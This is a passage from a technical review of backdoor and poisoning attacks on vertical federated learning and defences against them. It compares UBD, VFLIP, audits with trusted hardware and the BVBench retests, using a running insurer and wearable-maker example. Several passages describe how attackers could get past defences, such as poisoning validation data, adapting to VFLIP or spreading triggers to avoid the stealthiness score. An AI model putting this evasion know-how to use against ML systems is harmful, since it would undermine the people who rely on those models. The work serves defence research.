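The insurer takes the class with the highest rate as the target. Suppose four numbers in the wearable maker's embedding average (1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0) for clean low-risk customers and (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8) for the suspect cluster. The candidate trigger is the difference, (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2), which is the kind of pattern that *VILLAIN* uses.

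The insurer then retrains the top model, but not the bottom models, on the validation embeddings with and without the trigger. The loss rewards the true label in both cases and penalises the target label when the trigger is present. It also keeps the averages and variances inside the top model close to those recorded during training, which helps preserve ordinary accuracy.

Chen and colleagues tested UBD in a two-party setting against gradient replacement and *VILLAIN*. On NUS-WIDE, UBD reduced the success rate of gradient replacement from 96% to 5% and main-task accuracy from 87% to 84%. On ImageNette, it reduced the success rates of both attacks to zero. Their comparison with BTI-DBF, a defence that also reconstructs triggers, is unreliable because the results reported for BTI-DBF on CINIC-10 and ImageNette are identical to the last decimal.

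It is not clear why UBD works. On CINIC-10, its clustering found 53% of the samples that *VILLAIN* had poisoned and wrongly flagged 44% of the clean ones, which is close to guessing. Yet the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to an average of 5.7%, although this varied widely between runs. A rough estimate of the trigger may be enough, or retraining on clean samples may account for much of the drop by itself. The paper does not include a test of retraining alone, which could settle this.

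UBD also makes three assumptions that an attacker could violate. If the attacker poisoned more than half of the target class, the smaller cluster would be the clean one. If it planted a separate trigger for each class, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, UBD would remove only one of them. The assumption that the validation data are clean is a bigger problem, because the insurer knows the labels but the wearable maker still supplies its part of the embeddings. If the wearable maker added the trigger to low-risk customers in the validation data too, the subtraction would cancel the trigger out.

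### Checking embeddings at prediction time

VFLIP, a defence by Cho and colleagues, checks for combinations of embeddings that were unfamiliar in training. In a clean-label attack, the wearable maker adds its trigger only to low-risk customers' data during training. It later adds the trigger to high-risk applicants' data, which pairs its triggered embedding with the clinic's high-risk embeddings for the first time.

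The insurer saves the embeddings from the last pass of training and uses them to train a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden parts of its input. The network practises restoring one party's embedding, sometimes from all the others and sometimes from a single one. It needs no clean data, because the trigger's association with low-risk customers is part of the pattern it should learn. For each new applicant:

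- The autoencoder predicts each party's embedding from each other party's embedding alone.
- If the prediction is too far from what the party sent, this counts as a vote against that party. The usual threshold was two standard deviations above the average distance in training.
- If the votes against a party exceed half the number of parties, the insurer discards its embedding.
- The autoencoder rebuilds all the embeddings from those that remain, and the top model makes its prediction from the rebuilt ones.

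Suppose the wearable maker adds its trigger for a high-risk applicant, and the clinic and the insurer each supply an embedding that looks high risk. From each of these two embeddings, the autoencoder predicts an untriggered, high-risk embedding for the wearable maker. The triggered embedding matches neither prediction, so the wearable maker gets two votes against it and the insurer discards its message. The triggered embedding may also produce a vote against the clinic, but with three parties, one vote is not enough to discard the clinic's message.

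With two parties, VFLIP can never discard anything, because its voting rule requires more than one vote and a party can receive at most one. With four parties, all three others must vote against the attacker. The paper does not discuss this effect of the rule. Cho and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the parties are attackers, and they tested VFLIP with four and eight parties.

The attacks tested were *VILLAIN* and the BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the defences VFLIP, UBD and FILTER, as reported by their own designers. In the VFLIP rows, one of the four parties was an attacker that knew the training labels.

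| Defence | Attack | Main-task accuracy, without and with defence | Attack success rate, without and with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FILTER | *VILLAIN* | 72.3%, 70.7% | 91.0%, 10.5% |
| FILTER | BackSplitVFL | 72.6%, 69.5% | 94.0%, 0.2% |
| FILTER | BadVFL (Naseri) | 71.9%, 70.2% | 73.1%, 23.3% |
| UBD | Gradient replacement | 73.5%, 76.5% | 94.1%, 1.7% |
| UBD | *VILLAIN* | 82.5%, 82.5% | 99.8%, 1.4% |
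| VFLIP | *VILLAIN* | 75.5%, 73.9% | 99.8%, 2.8% |
| VFLIP | BadVFL (Xuan) | 76.9%, 75.5% | 97.5%, 5.5% |

The three teams used different models, numbers of parties and amounts of poison, so the rows can't be used to tell which defence is best. VFLIP kept the success rate of both attacks below 9% on CIFAR-10 when three of the eight parties were colluding attackers, but main-task accuracy fell by three to four percentage points. On Bank Marketing, about 17% of the triggered samples still received the target label.

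Cho and colleagues also tested VFLIP against an attacker who knows about it. In the last pass of training, the attacker adds the trigger to some customers outside the target class, so that the autoencoder learns to accept these combinations. This helped the attacker only slightly, and it also taught the top model that the trigger appears with other labels, which weakened the backdoor. Like RVFR and CoPur, VFLIP depends on overlap between the parties' data.

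*General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the model's response to each sample instead. Its two measures, class activation probability and class activation contribution, estimate how likely a sample is to contain a backdoor. They draw on the link between triggered samples and the target label, and on differences in how the model responds to clean and triggered samples. Yuan and colleagues report high detection accuracy on tabular and image data. A warning does not give the insurer the applicant's correct risk class, so the insurer would still have to assess the applicant some other way.

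### Attackers without a target

The confusional autoencoder, UBD, VFLIP and FILTER were not tested against attacks that only lower accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' detector also looks for backdoors with a target label. UBD searches for a target class, and FILTER searches for samples that the model has learned suspiciously well. Noise has no target class and usually raises the loss, so neither method has an obvious way to detect it. VFLIP might flag a noisy embedding because it doesn't fit the other embeddings.

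Yang, Fan and colleagues, in *A Robust Detection and Correction Framework for GNN-based Vertical Federated Learning*, do address attackers without a target. Their defence, RDC-GVFL, is for graph data and acts after honest training. The insurer asks for embeddings of validation customers and measures each party's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Let $F(S)$ be 1 if the top model classifies a customer correctly using only the parties in $S$, and 0 otherwise. With $M$ parties, the contribution of party $i$ is

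$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\bigr).$$

This is the average change when the party joins, taken over all possible joining orders. Suppose the model is right whenever it has the insurer's embedding or has only the clinic's, and wrong otherwise. The wearable maker turns a right prediction wrong in only one of the six orders, when it joins straight after the clinic, so its contribution is −1/6. The clinic's is 1/3 and the insurer's is 5/6. The insurer adds up each party's contributions over all validation customers and blames the party with the lowest total.

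For each new applicant, the insurer then replaces the blamed party's embedding. It finds the training customer whose embeddings from the other parties are most similar to the applicant's, and uses the embedding the blamed party sent for that customer. The validation labels make this possible even with two parties, where comparing embeddings alone can't show which party is lying.

On the Cora citation network with two parties, the main-task accuracies were:

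| Attack | No defence | Embedding discarded | Embedding replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 54.1% | 70.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 69.9% | 53.0% | 70.8% |
| Missing embedding | 53.0% | 53.0% | 70.8% |
| Reversed signs | 20.5% | 53.0% | 70.8% |

The defence helps greatly against reversed signs but hardly at all against this amount of noise. Without an attack, it lowers performance by nine points, because it always treats one partner as the attacker and replaces the data of whichever contributes least. When there was an attacker in the tests, the defence identified it at least 78% of the time, and every time when embeddings were missing or reversed. Yang and colleagues assume that there is only one attacker and that it treats validation customers like any others.

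*Secure weighted aggregation for VFL with malicious passive parties* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses poisoning that hinders training. Its scheme calculates a maximum tolerance distance and filters out the embeddings of suspected poisoned samples. A simple distance limit could also remove customers from rare classes, who differ from the majority, so the scheme adjusts its weights to work when a few classes contain most of the data. It also masks and encrypts the embeddings to protect the partners' privacy. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy about 5% to 10% higher than recent related work. A distance filter would probably miss Tasneem's swapping attack, which sends genuine embeddings for the wrong customers.

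### Auditing the partner's computation

An audit can check whether the partner computed an embedding correctly instead of judging whether the embedding looks normal. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* proposes such an audit, VeFIA, and a non-targeted attack that it should catch. The attacker trains honestly and uses inferred labels to build a substitute for the top model. It then finds one fixed change to its data and one to its bottom model that cause wrong predictions but keep the embeddings close to the true ones. Across four datasets, the attack lowered accuracy by 34 points on average, for example from 97% to 62% on medical images.

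VFLIP caught only 28% to 34% of the false embeddings in this test, and about half of the embeddings it flagged were genuine. Half of all the embeddings were false, so its flagging was little better than guessing. Two other detectors did no better. However, the experiment had only two parties, and VFLIP's published voting rule can't flag anything with two. The researchers must have changed the rule, so the result is little evidence of how VFLIP performs with four or more parties.

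For the audit, the wearable maker needs a processor with a trusted execution environment, which even the processor's owner can't read or alter. The researchers used Intel's version, SGX. Before the parties match their customers, the program inside this environment records a hash of the wearable maker's dataset. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change. After training, the program also records a hash of the bottom model once the model passes an accuracy test.

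When the insurer requests predictions, it secretly tells the protected program which ones to check. The program confirms that the data and model still match their hashes, then runs the first layers of the bottom model. Because the protected area is slow, an outside coordinator runs the remaining layers. The insurer compares the result with the embedding that the wearable maker sent. In the tests, this comparison caught every false embedding it checked and raised no false alarms. The parties add noise to the output of the first layers to limit what the coordinator can learn about the data. This noise lowered accuracy by about half a point on average.

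The chance of catching a dishonest partner depends on how many predictions the insurer can check. If the partner tampers with $T$ of $N$ predictions and the insurer checks $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-\binom{N-T}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

The paper's 5.4% threshold for 99.99% detection averages results from very different systems. On Bank Marketing, where the bottom model is small, the insurer could check 34% of predictions without delaying the service, and detection was almost certain when 0.1% of predictions were tampered with. On CIFAR-10 it could check only 0.35%, or about 52 of 15,000. The measured threshold there was 11%, but the formula gives 16%, possibly because there were too few trials to measure such a small chance of failure. If the wearable maker changed the result for a single applicant, the audit would catch it 34% of the time at the Bank Marketing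 rate and 0.35% of the time at the CIFAR-10 rate.

The researchers tested the audit only against their non-targeted attack, but it should also catch a partner that substitutes an embedding to get a chosen label. It would not catch a trigger already present in the records when the program hashed them. The paper also does not explain how to verify records that arrive later, such as a new applicant's heart rates. The insurer has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and it has to trust a coordinator not to collude with the wearable maker. The wearable maker also has to agree to run the protected program on its own machine.

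## Retesting attacks and defences under common conditions

The papers that introduced VFLIP, UBD and FILTER each tested their defence on their own choice of models, as did the papers that introduced the attacks. Zhao and colleagues instead ran nine attacks and eight defences in one training system, called BVBench. The attacks are *VILLAIN*, the two named BadVFL, LFBA, HijackVFL, BackSplitVFL, LMP, PMP and BAEVFL, the 2025 attack on encryption-protected training. All nine have a target label. *VFLAIR*, the earlier benchmark by Zou and colleagues, included few attacks of this kind.

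### One set-up for every method

The attacked systems in the original papers differed in almost every part. Their top models had between one and four layers, and their learning rates ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. In BVBench, every system has a two-layer top model and trains for 50 passes through the data, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Zhao and colleagues kept these settings the same for all datasets because they believe an active party could not tune them for each task in practice.

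They used CIFAR-10, cut into two halves, to check their versions of the attacks against the published results. The other five datasets have natural divisions:

- Satellite has 3,927 samples of satellite images in four classes, divided among 16 parties.
- KUHAR has 20,750 samples of phone motion-sensor readings in 18 classes, with two parties.
- PTB-XL has 16,244 heart recordings with patient data in five classes, with three parties.
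- Vehicle has 78,823 samples of sensor readings from passing vehicles in three classes, with two parties.
- NUS-WIDE has 269,648 samples, here in two classes, with five parties.

Data like these are scarce. *VertiBench* (2023), the source of Satellite, Vehicle and NUS-WIDE, attributes this to privacy concerns that keep owners from publishing distributed data, as does *MARS-VFL*, the source of KUHAR and PTB-XL. Even the natural divisions are mostly between kinds of sensor, not between companies like the insurer and the wearable maker.

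### How a useless trigger can score 50%

Zhao and colleagues measure main-task accuracy with macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, and recall, the share of the class's members that the model classifies correctly. The model in the earlier example, which rates every applicant low risk and is right 90% of the time, has an F1 score of 94.7% for "low" and zero for the other two classes, so its macro-F1 is only 31.6%.

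The benchmark's attack success rate also gives each class the same weight. Let $C$ be the number of classes and $q_{c\to t}$ the share of triggered samples from class $c$ that receive the target label $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_t=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}q_{c\to t}.$$

The sum includes the target class itself, so an attacker gets credit for samples that the model would have put there anyway.

Suppose the insurer's model, without any working trigger, sorts applicants like this:

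| True class | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Medium | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| High | 10% | 30% | 60% |

An attacker who targets "low" with a trigger that has no effect scores 36.7%, the average of the first column. The corresponding scores for "medium" and "high" are 35.0% and 28.3%. The three scores add up to 100%, so their average is 33.3%.

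This holds for any model. Each row adds up to 1, because every sample gets some label. If the trigger does nothing, the average over all target labels is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}q_{c\to t}=\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{t}q_{c\to t}=\frac{C}{C^2}=\frac{1}{C}.$$

Chance level is therefore 50% on NUS-WIDE, 33.3% on Vehicle and 10% on CIFAR-10, regardless of the model's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues do not mention this baseline. It follows from their formula if their published scores are averages over all target labels, and there is good evidence that they are. They call the scores class-averaged, and on all five natural datasets the mean over the nine attacks matches, to two decimals, the undefended score in their defence tests, a score they do average over target classes. In practice the attacker trains a new model for each target, so a useless trigger may score slightly above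 or below $1/C$.

A simple correction makes the scores easier to compare. If samples from the target class always keep their label, the success rate on all other classes is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-1/C}{1-1/C}.$$

A score of 55% on NUS-WIDE then means that the trigger changed about one in ten of the labels it had to change.

### The attack results

The table gives the benchmark's attack success rates in per cent.

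| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 10.0 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| BackSplitVFL | 88.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| LMP | 92.0 | 69.4 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| PMP | 49.6 | 29.8 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| HijackVFL | 64.1 | 38.9 | 7.8 | 28.8 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| LFBA | 26.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
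| BadVFL (Xuan) | 57.2 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| BadVFL (Naseri) | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 49.9 |
| BAEVFL | 68.1 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| *VILLAIN* | 10.0 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 40.9 | 55.3 |

Several middling scores match what a trigger with no effect would get, including BAEVFL's 33.3% on Vehicle and the 49.9% for BadVFL by Naseri and colleagues on NUS-WIDE. The correction also changes the comparison between datasets. Before it, the nine attacks average 37% on Satellite and 20% on KUHAR, which makes Satellite look much easier to attack. After it, both averages are about 16%. The corrected averages for Vehicle and NUS-WIDE are 61% and 66%.

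Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack is consistently strong. BackSplitVFL is a partial exception, because its lowest score is 72%, on a dataset where chance level is under 6%. But it lowered macro-F1 on Satellite from 66.8% to 57.2%, a drop that an insurer might notice.

The measure may understate the success of BadVFL, by Naseri and colleagues. Their attack moves samples from one source class to one target class, while BVBench averages over all classes. If Zhao and colleagues kept the single source class, an attack that worked every time would score only about 20% on CIFAR-10, because only samples from the source and target classes, two of the ten, would be classified as the target. The measured 15.5% could then reflect a moderately successful attack.

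### Inventors' results and retests

The gap between the original result and the retest is largest for *VILLAIN*. Bai and colleagues measured a 98.7% success rate on CIFAR-10, but the rate in the benchmark was 9.99%, which is chance level.

Other teams have also rerun this attack on CIFAR-10, mostly with results close to the inventors'. In systems with four parties, Cho and colleagues measured 87.0% when the attacker had to infer the labels and 99.8% when it knew them. Hu and colleagues measured 91.0% when testing FILTER, and Chen and colleagues measured 99.8% when testing UBD. In the 2026 triggerless study, however, Liu and colleagues measured 7.9% with four passive parties but 99% with two parties. BVBench also uses two parties on CIFAR-10, so that study does not explain its low score.

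BVBench's set-up differs from that of Bai and colleagues in at least four ways. It uses ResNet18 bottom models instead of VGG16-type ones, a two-layer top model instead of a three-layer one, Adam instead of plain gradient descent, and embeddings of 512 numbers instead of 64. The bottom model is an unlikely cause, because Bai and colleagues also tried four other image networks and their attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 with each. Embedding length could matter more. In the original tests, the trigger had to cover at least 16 of the 64 positions to work reliably on every dataset, and 16 positions are only 3% of a 512-number embedding. *VILLAIN* also relies on raising the attacker's learning rate, which may have a different effect with Adam.

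The new implementation may also contain an error. Zhao and colleagues wrote to the inventors when a rerun did not match the published result, but they do not report which methods were affected or what the inventors answered. They also give no result for *VILLAIN* with its original settings. If their code reached 98% with those settings and 10% with the common ones, the attack would be fragile. Without that test, the 10% is weak evidence against an attack that worked for three other teams.

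The retests support the benchmark better for the BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues. They reported a success rate of 95.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.2% in BVBench. Cho and colleagues got 97.5% when the attacker knew the labels but only 30.6% when it had to infer them. They used a poisoning budget of 10% instead of 50% in the second case, so poorer labels may not be the only reason for the drop. Either way, the attack's success rate on this dataset depends heavily on the set-up.

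### A targeted attack that only does damage

*VILLAIN* had its most extreme result on KUHAR, where its attack success rate was 0.04% and macro-F1 on untouched samples fell from 62.93% to 12.43%. The trigger almost never worked, and the attack badly damaged the normal performance that a backdoor is meant to preserve.

This is still a targeted attack under the definition in the 2022 survey by Liu and colleagues, but it has the effect of a non-targeted one. The insurer would notice such a fall at once. The attack would have worked for a wearable maker that wanted to ruin the model, but not for one that wanted cheap policies for certain applicants.

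The score of 0.04% is also too low for a trigger that has no effect. Chance level on KUHAR is 5.6%, and even a broken model that gave every sample the same label would average 5.6% over the 18 targets. The model must have learned to avoid whichever label the attacker had chosen. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that label inference failed and the attacker put its trigger mostly on samples from other classes. This would teach the top model to treat the trigger as evidence against the target label.

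Other attacks caused similar damage. BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues), BAEVFL, PMP and LFBA each lowered macro-F1 on KUHAR by 21 to 25 percentage points, and only PMP had an attack success rate much above chance. On PTB-XL, *VILLAIN* lowered macro-F1 from 43.9% to 26.2%, and its attack success rate was only six points above chance. In Zhao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, *VILLAIN* lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 71.5%, although they write that all the attacks preserved it.

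These cases weaken the argument that a backdoor is hard to notice because it doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary inputs. Accuracy barely changed in the original experiments, but an attacker who can't tune its method to the dataset may lower accuracy enough to be noticed before the backdoor works.

### What changes an attack's success

On Satellite, almost every attack did best when the target was the largest class. Part of this advantage would exist without a trigger, since a model trained on uneven data tends to err towards the largest class. The advantage grew when the attacker planted a separate trigger for each class. With one target at a time, BackSplitVFL succeeded 100% of the time, whichever class was the target. With four triggers at once, all of them led to the largest class, so the attack succeeded every time for that class and never for the other three. Its average success rate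 was 25%, which is chance level.

The quality of the attacker's labels mattered on only some datasets. Zhao and colleagues tested this with LFBA, which they call the best-performing attack in the benchmark, although BackSplitVFL and LMP scored higher on average. Poorer labels sharply reduced LFBA's success on Vehicle. On Satellite, the attack failed even when the researchers gave it the true labels. The PTB-XL result is harder to explain, because the attack success rate was 78% even though LFBA's own label inference worked badly there.

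BAEVFL's results depended heavily on chance. On Vehicle, its success rate fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive passes through the data and returned to 100% two passes later. Changing the random seed, which sets a run's starting weights and the order of its samples, also changed this pattern. An experimenter could therefore report a 100% success rate by stopping training at the right moment.

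These jumps may also explain why BAEVFL's average on Vehicle is 33.33%, which is chance level to two decimals. If the trigger sent every sample to one class regardless of the target, one target would score 100% and the other two 0%, which gives that average. A trigger can strongly affect the predictions without giving the attacker control over them. The benchmark's main comparison doesn't include variation between runs, so small differences between attacks could be due to chance. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, ran their main experiments five times and published the spread.

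The number of parties changes how much of the top model's input the attacker controls. Zhao and colleagues varied the number on Satellite from two, where the attacker supplies half the input, to 16, where it supplies about 6%. Triggers in embeddings tended to keep their advantage over triggers in raw features across this range, but with 16 parties *VILLAIN* scored below three of the four attacks that use raw features. On NUS-WIDE, two of those four beat BackSplitVFL by more than 16 points. The attacker's share of the input doesn't predict which datasets are vulnerable. It is a fifth on NUS-WIDE, where most attacks did well, and a half on KUHAR, where most failed.

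In BVBench, two attackers on NUS-WIDE did substantially better than one when they had the same target. When they worked independently towards different targets, their success fell well below that of a single attacker. NUS-WIDE has only two classes in this benchmark, so if both triggers are present on the same sample, one of these attackers has to fail. Naseri and colleagues had found almost no gain from a second attacker, but their two attackers divided a single trigger.

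### Successful triggers are easy to spot

Zhao and colleagues measured how unusual an attacker's embeddings look to the active party. For each sample, they take the largest absolute number in a party's embedding and find the share $F$ of that party's training embeddings with a smaller value. The stealthiness score is

$$S=\min\bigl(1,\;2(1-F)\bigr).$$

An embedding in the lower half of the range scores 1. One that exceeds 99% of the training embeddings scores 0.02.

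The researchers then measured how well this score separates clean samples from triggered ones. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a random clean sample looks more normal than a random triggered one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The value approached 1 for attacks that worked well, but was only about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time. The insurer doesn't need labels for this check, so it can be used on new applicants. Results with and without labels were closely correlated (up to 0.98).

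BackSplitVFL keeps its embeddings within the maximum for clean embeddings, but a limit at the 99th percentile catches it easily. That limit would also flag about 1% of honest embeddings. If one applicant in 1,000 carries a trigger, the insurer would get roughly ten false alarms from the wearable maker's embeddings for every real one. Investigating those eleven applicants would still cost less than investigating all 1,000, and a partner whose embeddings kept exceeding the limit would stand out over time.

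The finding applies to attackers who did not know about the score. Because the score depends only on the largest number in an embedding, an attacker could look for a trigger that spreads small changes over many positions. Li, Ma and colleagues describe their attack in *Silent Poisoning* as stealthy, but BVBench does not include it. It is not yet known whether an attack can be both reliable and hard to detect under common conditions.

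### No defence did everything

Zhao and colleagues judge a defence by three measures: macro-F1 on untouched samples, attack success, and utility recovery, which is macro-F1 on triggered samples after the defence is applied.

Four of the eight defences were made for vertical federated learning: VFLIP, UBD, the detector by Yuan and colleagues (called GBD in the benchmark), and VFLMonitor, a 2025 detector that compares the most likely classes for each party. The other four are general techniques that set small gradients to zero, add noise to gradients, normalise embeddings or randomly drop parts of them. The table gives percentages for two datasets, averaged over the nine attacks and all targets. The accuracy columns apparently describe systems without an attack, because the average macro-F1 under the nine attacks on KUHAR would be 46%, not 63%.

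| Defence | NUS-WIDE accuracy | NUS-WIDE attack success | NUS-WIDE recovery | KUHAR accuracy | KUHAR attack success | KUHAR recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 82.8 | 49.4 | 62.8 | 20.5 | 27.2 |
| VFLIP | 41.9 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| VFLMonitor | 76.7 | 60.1 | 73.2 | 26.2 | 7.1 | 16.2 |
| UBD | 76.9 | 72.5 | 59.0 | 50.6 | 21.5 | 28.5 |
| GBD | 74.0 | 71.8 | 47.9 | 60.0 | 15.2 | 26.0 |
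| Gradient pruning | 78.7 | 79.1 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 20.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient noise | 75.9 | 54.4 | 71.6 | 40.9 | 15.7 | 22.2 |
| Embedding normalisation | 76.7 | 54.0 | 68.3 | 57.5 | 13.6 | 37.2 |
| Embedding dropout | 78.7 | 78.4 | 54.8 | 27.0 | 17.2 | 17.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no defence preserves accuracy, blocks attacks and restores correct predictions at once. That is true across the five datasets, but on NUS-WIDE the chance level is 50%, and even a perfect defence could not be expected to push attack success below that. Gradient noise reduced attack success there to 54.4%, close to chance, while it lowered accuracy by about two points and restored most predictions. Embedding normalisation did nearly as well.

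Neither result carried over to the other datasets. The same gradient noise lowered macro-F1 from 41.9% to 14.2% on PTB-XL and from 63.7% to 41.0% on Satellite, probably because gradient sizes differ between tasks. Embedding normalisation left attack success on Vehicle unchanged at about 74%. VFLMonitor has a similar problem, because the best setting for the number of likely classes it compares varies with the dataset.

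VFLIP's results suggest that the defended model predicted the same class for nearly every sample. On NUS-WIDE, the model's macro-F1 was 41.94% both with and without triggers, and attack success was exactly 50.00%. A model that always predicted one class would produce these results if about 72% of the samples belonged to that class. Similar behaviour on Satellite would explain why VFLIP reduced attack success to below 10% for three of the target classes but raised it for the largest one, because a model that puts nearly every sample in the largest class would put most triggered samples there too.

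VFLIP performed much better in its original evaluation. Cho and colleagues tested it on a five-class version of NUS-WIDE with four parties and an attacker who knew the labels. VFLIP reduced the success rate of *VILLAIN* from 100% to 6.3%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 82.4% to 80.5%. VFLIP may work only with careful tuning, or the benchmark's settings may have stopped its autoencoder from learning. Two of the benchmark's five natural datasets have only two parties, too few for VFLIP's published voting rule. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report strong detection on one of these, Vehicle, so they must have changed the rule.

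UBD preserved accuracy fairly well but hardly affected the attacks. On Vehicle, average attack success fell only from 73.7% to 72.1%, whereas Chen and colleagues, who proposed UBD, had reported a fall from 99.8% to 1.4% for *VILLAIN* on CIFAR-10. Different definitions of attack success may account for a little of this difference. Chen and colleagues exclude samples already in the target class from the formula UBD uses to find that class. A success rate near zero by that definition would be near chance level in BVBench, which on Vehicle is 33%, still far below 72%.

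The defences did worse against several attackers. When two attackers had the same target, most defences left the attackers' success rate close to the undefended level. When the targets differed, a defence that blocked one attacker sometimes helped the other. VFLIP did this, which is expected of a model that favours a single class.

### How far the retests can be trusted

Testing methods under common conditions removes one source of unfairness but can introduce another if the methods aren't tuned for each dataset. Zhao and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper. Where the paper covered none of the benchmark's datasets, they used its CIFAR-10 settings, and where it gave no value, they searched for the best one on CIFAR-10. They then applied these settings to heart recordings and motion-sensor data. This is a reasonable test of attacks, because a real attacker gets only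 one training run and cannot tune its method either. It is harsher on defences, because a defender can tune. An insurer can store its partners' embeddings, try several versions of VFLIP on them and check each version's accuracy on its own labelled customers, so it would have rejected one that reduced macro-F1 to 0.3%.

Other conditions favoured the attackers, who were given the label knowledge their methods require, although Zhao and colleagues consider it out of reach in practice. A lack of information therefore does not explain the low scores on KUHAR and Satellite. A determined opponent might still do better by adapting the attack to the data and the defence.

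More than half of the methods had no official code, so the researchers wrote much of the software themselves. The benchmark covers only neural networks that give each sample a single label, not the decision trees or logistic regression that many systems use. It also includes no tests of noise, missing embeddings or Tasneem's swapping attack. Its only evidence about general loss of accuracy is the damage on KUHAR, which the attackers did not intend.

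BVBench also omits attacks that begin only at prediction time. Liu and colleagues tested their triggerless attack against eight existing defences, which had little effect on it. They then designed a defence specifically for the prediction phase, but it still had trouble on the more complex datasets. Nobody has repeated those tests in BVBench. The teams whose methods did badly in BVBench do not appear to have published replies, so the only evidence in the dispute over *VILLAIN* is the reported results.

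## What is known about deployed systems

Companies that use vertical federated learning publish little about their systems. Their published accounts often describe decision trees or logistic regression, while most attack experiments used neural networks.

### Who uses it

WeBank uses vertical federated learning to judge the credit risk of small businesses. The bank has its customers' credit records, and its partner, an invoice centre, has their invoices, which stay on the centre's servers. Chen Tianjian, a deputy general manager in WeBank's AI department, told the news outlet DigFin that the model had halved defaults on these loans.

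Advertising is the other main commercial use. Liu and colleagues' 2022 survey lists systems at ByteDance, Tencent, JD and Huawei. Tencent's connects advertisers with advertising platforms. *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also describes the ByteDance and Tencent systems, but it relies on an earlier survey, so it does not establish that either was still running in 2025.

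Most published work in health care is research rather than deployment. The 2022 survey mentions studies that predict cancer survival, or hearing loss after surgery for a tumour near the inner ear. Qian and colleagues describe a product in use, Ant Group's SecretFlow, which helps hospitals classify diagnoses. But they attribute its accuracy to samples from several institutions, which sounds more like horizontal federated learning, where hospitals combine data on different patients.

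Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, write that very few systems have reached real-world use, whereas the 2022 survey describes significant growth in commercial projects. Both can be true if the number of projects started near zero, but neither paper gives a count. Wu and colleagues attribute the low adoption partly to how rarely records match across databases. Among 1,000 databases sampled from a collection based on Wikidata, a public database of general facts, they found that records matched completely in only 0.2% of potential partnerships. This probably exaggerates the problem for a bank and a shop, which can match customers by phone number.

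### Which models they run

ByteDance's and Tencent's advertising systems use decision trees. In *A Vertical Federated Learning Method for Interpretable Scorecard*, Zheng, Erihe and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Everbright Technology base their credit scorecard on logistic regression. Qian and colleagues do not specify which model WeBank uses. Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) write in *Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning* that practical applications use trees more widely than neural networks, but they give no count of federated systems.

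Some industry platforms also support neural networks. According to a guide to running Fedlearner, ByteDance's platform, it is built on TensorFlow, a library best known for neural networks. MindSpore's *Vertical Federated Learning Model Training* explains how to train a neural recommendation model across two parties. Advertising research also uses embeddings. *FedUD* (2024), for example, uses them to predict clicks across platforms. The attack experiments may therefore apply more directly to advertising than to credit scoring.

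### How two companies build a tree

A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether a heart rate is above 80, that leads each person to a leaf with a score. Boosted trees add up the scores of many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. In SecureBoost, a design that Fedlearner implements, the insurer and the wearable maker would build each tree like this:

- The insurer computes two numbers for each customer, the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the customer's current score. It encrypts them and sends them to the wearable maker.
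- The wearable maker sorts the customers by each of its features, divides them into buckets, adds up the encrypted numbers in each bucket and returns the sums.
- The insurer decrypts the sums and calculates which split would reduce the loss most.
- If the best split uses the wearable maker's data, the insurer sends back a pointer, such as "fifth feature, 120th value". Only the wearable maker knows that this means a heart rate of 80. It stores the threshold and reports which customers go left and which go right.

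For each new applicant, the insurer follows the tree and asks the wearable maker whether to go left or right at each question the wearable maker owns.

Let $G$ and $H$ be the sums of the first and second derivatives over a group of customers, and let $Q=G^2/(H+\lambda)$. If $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ are the same quantity for the customers on the left and right sides of a split, the value of the split is

$$\tfrac12\,(Q_L+Q_R-Q)-\gamma.$$

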